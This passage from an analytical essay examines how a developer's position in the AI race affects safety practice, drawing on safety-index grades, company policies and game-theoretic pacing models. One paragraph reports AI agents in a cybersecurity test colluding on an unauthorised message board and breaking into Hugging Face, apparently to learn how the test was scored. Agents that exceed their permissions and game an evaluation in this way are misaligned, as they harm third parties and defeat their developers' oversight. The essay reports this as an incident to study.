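Trailing athletes therefore took more risk without failing more often than they would have in the lead. But this didn't necessarily win them medals, since a successful lift moved an athlete in tenth place up by only 1.6 places on average.

The contest models suggest that a competitor needs a bigger gamble the further behind it is, yet the lowest-ranked weightlifters took no more risk than the leaders. A few extra kilograms can't take a lifter from twentieth place to first, and an attempt at a much heavier weight would almost certainly fail. An AI developer might have a wider choice of gambles, including research that could produce a large jump.

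*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examines professional teams that start a two-stage tournament from unequal positions. It finds no support for the theoretical prediction that the trailing team will take more risk in the final stage because it has nothing to lose.

Patent-race experiments mostly measure effort rather than risk. Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model in 2002 and found that leaders did not outspend rivals who were only moderately behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but players in general invested more the further they had progressed, so being tied may have had little to do with it. The experiment can't show whether the players who were behind would also have accepted more risk.

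### Safety grades by position in the race

Nobody can run such an experiment on AI developers, but outsiders can compare their published safety practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in three of the six areas.

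| Developer | Position | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading, US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Leading, US | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Leading, US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | Trailing, US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Trailing, China | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba | Trailing, China | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
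| xAI | Trailing, US | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Trailing, China | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Trailing, France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The three leading developers have the three highest scores. If scores were unrelated to position, this would happen about one time in 84. The leaders average 2.3, and the other six average 0.8.

Part of that gap reflects how much the companies publish. In risk assessment, which depends on companies describing their own tests, OpenAI got a C+ while Zhipu AI and Alibaba failed. In current harms, which includes outside tests of how models behave, OpenAI got a C and the two Chinese companies a C-, well above Meta. Companies also get credit in the index for answering the institute's own survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

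The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Axios points out that several of the institute's judges are prominent critics of the race, so the panel isn't neutral about the danger. Axios also reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

Even a truly careless developer may neglect safety for reasons other than catching up. A small company may have nobody to run safety tests, or its managers may think the danger is exaggerated. Meta cannot easily blame a lack of money, since it is far richer than Anthropic was when Anthropic wrote its first safety policy.

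The leaders' grades are also low in absolute terms. None of the nine companies ran trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, was a D+.

### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

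Some developers' safety policies take their competitors' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company may lower the safeguards it requires if it can confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

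On the safety scale in Armstrong's model, a company that normally worked at 0.8 could, under this rule, move down toward a rival at 0.3, but not below it. If all the leading developers had the same rule, one careless rival could lead them all to loosen their standards. But they couldn't keep undercutting one another, because each would have to stay above the rival that prompted the change.

The condition about overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can already download a dangerous model without safeguards gains little from access to another. But every AI that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger, whatever other developers have released.

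Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

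The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delaying highly capable models in some circumstances. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

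Neither commitment applies in a close race against even one careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Clear evidence of a large lead will be rare while the top American developers are a few months apart and keep their best models private. Strong evidence that every rival is careful may be even rarer. If five rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be about 33 percent.

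These policies resemble those of the leader in Armstrong's model, which takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. They are also consistent with the finding that participants in the race experiment chose less safely after a rival did. However, a company's lawyers and managers deliberate far longer than someone choosing a step in an online game.

Much of the retreat from promises to pause has come from leading developers. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have weakened or abandoned such promises, and three of these four are leaders. This doesn't mean that trailing developers are more careful, because most of them had made no such promises.

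A developer in the lead still faces commercial pressure to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those valuations. They also have to keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models. A leader that has taken a large financial risk may therefore find it harder to avoid taking safety risks.

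### Copying the leader

Some trailing developers may be taking a legal risk instead. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

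*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments met in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in promoting their own version, and there isn't enough public evidence to determine how much of the narrowing came from distillation.

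The company that copies bears most of this risk. It could lose access to the leader's models, face a lawsuit or come under trade restrictions. Copying can save it a great deal of research, but distillation alone can't put it ahead, because it can copy only what the leader has made available. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could use a comparable model, so a rival that took a month to copy the public model perfectly would still be about four and a half months behind Anthropic.

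Copying could still make another gamble more likely to succeed. In the earlier bell-curve example, a laggard that was 2 behind had an 8 percent chance of winning. If distillation halved its deficit, that chance would rise to 24 percent. But a developer that learns from the leader's outputs may also inherit the leader's approach, and the two would then tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the chance would rise only to 16 percent.

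A trailing competitor that can learn from the leader may also try harder. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found that players in an experiment invested significantly more if knowledge had spilled over from one competitor to another in the previous round. Distillation could have a similar effect if it leads investors to believe that the leader is still within reach.

### An accident at a leader and new safeguards at laggards

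The best-known AI accident of 2026 happened at a leading developer. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

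California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim yet, but the incident shows that a developer near the front can rank second for safety and still lose control of its agents.

Leaders may have more accidents partly because they have more chances to. If a leader runs ten times as many agents as a laggard, and each of its agents is half as likely to cause an incident, the leader would still have five times as many incidents. Its agents are also more capable, so they can do things that a weaker model would fail at. One accident at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that leaders are more careless than laggards, though it is good evidence that being ahead doesn't make a developer safe.

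Several Chinese developers have become more careful, according to the opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by outside evaluators, and DeepSeek paid another organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

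Some of these steps made the products less capable or less open. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed. Zhipu AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages. Even so, Anthropic's testers could usually get past the model's safeguards.

The grades in the *AI Safety Index* don't reflect either development, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June. The Hugging Face attack would probably lower OpenAI's score, and the new safeguards would raise those of several Chinese companies. The difference in safety between leading and trailing developers may therefore have been smaller by December than the index suggests.

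### Position, culture or regulation?

Regulation explains some of what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that five American developers, including xAI, published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The four Chinese and French developers in its index had no safety frameworks. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. A careless rival may give OpenAI grounds to relax its voluntary rules, but OpenAI must still meet its legal duties.

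Differences in law don't explain the rest of the pattern. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules, and it came last. Meta and xAI face much the same American laws as the leaders but scored far lower. The index's reviewers credit Chinese regulation for much of Zhipu AI's and Alibaba's scores, but DeepSeek, under the same government, scored about half as much.

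Differences in culture are easiest to see between companies in similar positions. Meta's score was twice xAI's, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They described Mistral's leadership as playing down the danger from advanced AI. Managers who don't believe in a risk have little reason to slow down for it, whether their company is ahead or behind.

The effects of culture and position are hard to separate across the whole group, because people who worried about dangerous AI founded all three leading laboratories. Their higher grades could come from that history rather than from being ahead. But a founder's concern doesn't guarantee a good grade. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before starting xAI, which received a failing grade.

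Changes within one company are more informative, since much of its culture and legal environment stays the same. Anthropic made its strictest promise to pause in September 2023, when its best public model was behind OpenAI's GPT-4. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, the same day, according to scaling01, that its employees gained access to Mythos Preview. If companies cut safety commitments mainly because they fall behind, Anthropic should have made the promise when it was ahead and withdrawn it when it was behind. The Chinese developers also added safeguards while they were still behind, under pressure from officials who were planning new AI laws.

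Position probably does matter, but more because competition puts pressure on leaders and laggards alike than because it makes developers generally reckless. Leaders cite their competitors when they explain why they won't promise to stop alone, and a laggard close behind gives them that reason even if it never overtakes them. How a company responds to the pressure seems to depend more on its managers and the law than on its position. This judgement is tentative because the index covers only nine developers and there are few changes of position to compare.

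## What a careful leader's margin is worth

Competition pushes leaders to hurry, but a developer that is far enough ahead can use some of its lead to improve safety. Its *spendable margin* is the number of months it can use this way and still expect to finish first. The estimate is the number of months between the leader's and the laggard's finishing dates, minus the months the laggard could save by taking risks, minus an allowance for a lucky breakthrough.

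In Gan's takeoff model, a developer with half the leader's compute finishes 4.1 months behind. Dropping all its safety research saves it 0.6 months, so the leader is still 3.5 months ahead, not accounting for luck.

Nobody has measured how large that allowance should be. Suppose the gap between the two finishing dates varies by luck, with a standard deviation of two months, and the leader will accept a 10 percent chance of losing. The leader then has to hold back 2.6 months, so its spendable margin is about 0.9 months, or four weeks.

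In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which is longer than that. But a leader that stops research early makes up much of the lost time, because its compute keeps growing. The table shows how far a six-week stop would set the leader back in this example.

| When the leader stops for six weeks | How much later it finishes | Laggard's chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
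| Never | – | 4% |
| At the start of the takeoff | 0.5 months | 7% |
| At month 9 | 0.8 months | 9% |
| Just before the end | 1.4 months | 14% |

The leader could therefore afford the delay at the start or in the middle, but not at the end.

The margin also depends on which risks the laggard is willing to take. The next table gives the leader's margin in months, before allowing for luck. A negative number means the laggard finishes first.

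| Laggard | Takes no extra risk | Drops safety research | Also turns away all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, starts three months later | 1.1 | 0.6 | −2.3 |
| Half the compute, same start | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| A fifth of the compute, same start | 10.2 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| A tenth of the compute, same start | 15.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 |

A leader has little time to spare if its rival has equal compute and is three months behind, which is roughly the gap between the top American developers. With the same amount of luck as before, a rival that drops its safety research already has a 38 percent chance of finishing first. If the leader delays six weeks at the start, that chance rises to 47 percent. The leader could stop for months and still be the clear favourite against a rival with a tenth of its compute.

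The leader can win back most of what the last column costs it by turning away its own customers too.

### What the months can buy

Anthropic wanted its six weeks mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Security work can protect the leader's margin as well as the public. If the laggard with half the compute stole the leader's model at month 15, it would finish 1.1 months behind instead of 4.1. A six-week delay at the start shortens the lead by half a month. Cutting the chance of such a theft by about 17 percentage points would offset that loss on average, before counting any other benefits.

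Alignment research takes longer to reduce risk. In Gan's model, safety researchers build up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. If 5 percent of compute goes to safety, a month of this research cuts the remaining danger by about 8 percent, and a year cuts it by 64 percent. These rates come from an illustrative scenario in which a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The scenario is somewhat pessimistic, so the comparisons between options are more useful than the percentages.

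The leader has good reasons to save some of its margin for late in the takeoff. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. By then, researchers can study the dangerous models directly instead of guessing about them, and they have better AI to help. The leader will also know more about how far behind the laggard is and whether its own models are misbehaving.

But an early pause can last longer for the same loss of lead. A leader that gives up one month of lead can pause for 2.7 months at the start of the takeoff, but only 1.2 months at month 15. What the leader learns during an early pause also makes all the later models safer. With a single developer, Gan's equations imply that the early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 70 percent, and the later one only to 73 percent.

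This comparison assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. If researchers learned about 2.1 times as much per month during the later pause, the two options would be equally good. In this model, AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff, so a doubling in the productivity of safety research seems quite possible. It would be less likely if the hardest safety problems need human judgement that AI can't speed up.

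A leader can also improve safety by giving up revenue instead of time. Suppose a single developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute and takes all of the extra compute from serving customers. It still finishes in 18 months, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 46 percent, a much larger improvement than either pause. However, its income also falls, which may leave it with fewer chips later.

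All this makes only the leader's own AI safer. A laggard that finishes a few months later with fewer precautions could still cause a disaster, unless the leader has shared its safety methods or can use its AI to prevent one.

### Why equal rivals don't slow down

The spendable margin measures how much a leader could slow down without losing. Gan studies how much developers would want to slow down, in a model of three equal developers that each choose how much compute to put into research. They race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The shared rule that is best for all three together would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

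The difference comes from what each developer counts when it considers waiting another month. Under the common rule, the only drawback of delay is that profits arrive later, so a month is worth waiting if it lowers the total danger by at least 0.25 percent. (The total danger is the sum of the small risks at each moment, which can exceed 100 percent.) A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.75 percent. Waiting also sets it back in the contest for the main commercial prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points, so it won't wait unless a month lowers the danger by at least 8.3 percent.

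The 18 months are an assumption, while the 69 months are a rather extreme result, since they require developers to put only 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

If only one developer adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of it comes from the restrained developer's own AI, since the chance would have fallen to 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't slowed at all.

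The restrained developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. A milder cut, from 50 to 10 percent of compute, leaves it with a 19 percent chance of the prize and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 68 percent.

The developers in Gan's comparison start level, so none of them has a lead to use up. The comparison leaves out the case where a leader is four months ahead and could slow down somewhat and still finish first.

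### More rivals, more speed

Developers have less room for caution when they have more rivals. In Gan's model, two equal developers take 27.7 months, while four or five take 14.6 months and have an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

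Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Tan makes a similar argument.

The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but when there are more, they make it more dangerous.

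In this model, a firm can also slow its rivals by committing to caution, as long as they believe it. Gan finds that when equal developers are racing and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer is worth without it, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. A leader with a single serious rival therefore has the best chance that its caution will lead the rival to slow down out of self-interest.

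### When two developers can pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any outside rule. Each firm can advance its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents how capable an AI the world can handle, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rate is

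exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The constants α and β measure how much each matters, and α is larger.

In the simplest case, the danger has a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose both firms are at the threshold. Their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if they race together than if they both keep pace with the threshold, so they are better off keeping pace if λ is higher than that. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, so it will slow down only if λ is higher still.

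With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When λ is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a firm would slow down at least briefly even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer stable. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would be 0.2 and 0.4. A leader could therefore make cooperation easier by publishing its safety research.

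A leader in this model may use up its whole margin. It stays at the threshold while the laggard races to catch up, and then both keep pace with the threshold. The leader can do this because the laggard stops racing once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed down against a rival that would never stop racing would earn about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. If safety is too far behind, though, even a leader with a cooperative rival prefers to race.

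Both firms have the same top speed here, and neither can make its AI more dangerous by skipping precautions. A poorer laggard would take longer to catch up, giving the leader more time at the safe level. If the laggard were willing to cut safety, the leader would find waiting for it much less attractive.

#### Hidden progress

In another version of the model, each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys the result, so a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead while its rival is still pacing itself.

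The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, the equations imply that pacing at λ = 0.6 breaks down if a cheater could secretly gain enough capability to raise its profits by more than 9 percent. At λ = 0.9 the limit is 84 percent, and above λ = 1 pacing can continue despite any delay.

A delay as long as Mythos Preview's three and a half months would give a cheater plenty of time, especially late in a takeoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay by tracking its unreleased models. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. The evaluators help only if rivals learn what they find, and a company might reasonably worry that the information would help a trailing rival catch up.

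### What leaders did in 2026

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

It is hard to tell how much of its margin Anthropic lost by delaying. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks improving them anyway. If so, the delay reduced its margin by less than six weeks. Another commenter replies that if the pause were only a cover for racing, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

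How much ground Anthropic lost by slowing also depends on what its rivals did. Anthropic chose to slow before anything had gone wrong, but RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same post, writes that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn. The comment cites no evidence, but if it is right, the gap between the two companies may hardly have changed.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

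Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. As an optimistic case, Häggström assumes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

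These are upper limits, because the developer can keep doing research with its older models while it waits. The 14-day version could fit within a margin of a few months. The legal version could use up more than the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual limit of the American lead over China, so it would work best if Chinese developers slowed down too.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

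Gan argues that audits won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from finishing early. Audits could still make development safer. If they led all three developers in the model to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 46 percent if the developers didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would bring it down to 4 percent.

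The audits could also have shown rivals how far ahead each company was, which would make pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

### Is it safer if a careful developer leads?

Amodei argues that a careful developer can do more good when it leads, because it has time to spend on safety and can influence other companies through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Those companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to match its practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

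This account comes from the head of the company that benefits from the argument, and a rival that shows interest in a practice may not adopt it properly. The mechanism is still plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. It works less well on a laggard that recruits from a different pool or whose managers dismiss the danger.

The case for leading depends on a laggard that copies the leader's safety methods and is too far behind to catch up by taking risks. In Armstrong's model, the laggard's enmity must also be low relative to the gap. A leader with an equally rich rival three months behind has influence but almost no spare time for safety work.

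#### Speeding everyone up

A developer has to race to get the lead, and that may make every developer move faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and that a developer can set a good example from second place. If the leader's example is still far from safe enough, setting it is a poor reason to speed up the field.

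This objection is strongest if laggards speed up when the leader does. They might, because investors give them more money or because they can copy a better model. A laggard that already puts everything it can into research can't add more effort, but it can still copy. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 77 percent if all three developers finish a month sooner. A developer that sped everyone up by a month would therefore have to use its lead to reduce the risk by at least as much.

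*Against racing to AGI* also questions the value of winning, arguing that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers and that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed. If a laggard can still defend itself after losing, both sides have less reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

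#### Handing the lead to someone worse

RogerDearnaley gives a numerical version of the case against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it develops AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if another company does. Stopping while the others continue would then make things worse.

The answer changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop. Suppose a joint slowdown had a 95 percent chance of going well. Anthropic would then be right to stop if it thought its rivals were at least 57 percent likely to follow. It might also be wrong to think its rivals are less careful. Every developer can believe this about the others, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

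The argument also doesn't apply to a leader that keeps enough of its margin to stay ahead. A developer that uses one month of a four-month margin probably still finishes first, so it gives up little of the advantage RogerDearnaley wants to protect. The argument matters most when the laggard is close behind and much less careful.

Many people worry most about China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that if careful developers don't build AI, authoritarian powers may end up controlling it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would be worth. A small advantage in AI models might not give China military dominance, which also depends on factors such as manufacturing, energy and alliances. If so, a brief Chinese lead would be much less dangerous than Amodei fears. This might not hold if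 the lead came at the end of a takeoff.

For a slowdown, the size of the American lead matters more than whether the United States should have a lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports export controls on chips, which widen the lead by slowing China. RogerDearnaley thinks the lead may already be growing because American companies have made distillation harder.

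Lifland thinks the leader's margin is still far too small. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have American developers resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

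In Gan's scenario, delaying the takeoff by a year, about the most the American lead over China would allow, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is still high. If the danger at full speed is much lower than 75 percent, or safety research goes faster than Gan assumes, a year might be enough to make the risk very small.

#### Binding everyone

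If each developer would slow down only when the others did, a rule binding all of them would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, and could leave them all better off. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while they race, according to UChicago Harris. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined and could prove they had slowed down, Scientific American reports. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that Anthropic's call wasn't genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

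The case for binding rules is strongest if a laggard would use any voluntary slowdown to overtake. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows that self-interest can be enough without such rules when the danger is high and both sides can see each other's progress. Gan finds that self-interest would also be enough if developers published all their capability research at once, since nobody could get ahead and they would choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. This would require the leader to give up its entire margin, and real developers would be tempted to hold back their best ideas.

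Rules have practical problems too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. A limit on research compute, for example, would require a way to tell when chips are being used for research and when the same chips are being used for customer service. Competition law may also block agreements between companies to slow down.

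An American law would free American developers from worrying about one another, so they could use all of their shared lead over China for safety, but no more than that. The common rule in Gan's model delays the takeoff by 51 months, more than four times the longest lead that Amodei describes as usual, so it would have to bind Chinese developers too, unless they fell much further behind.
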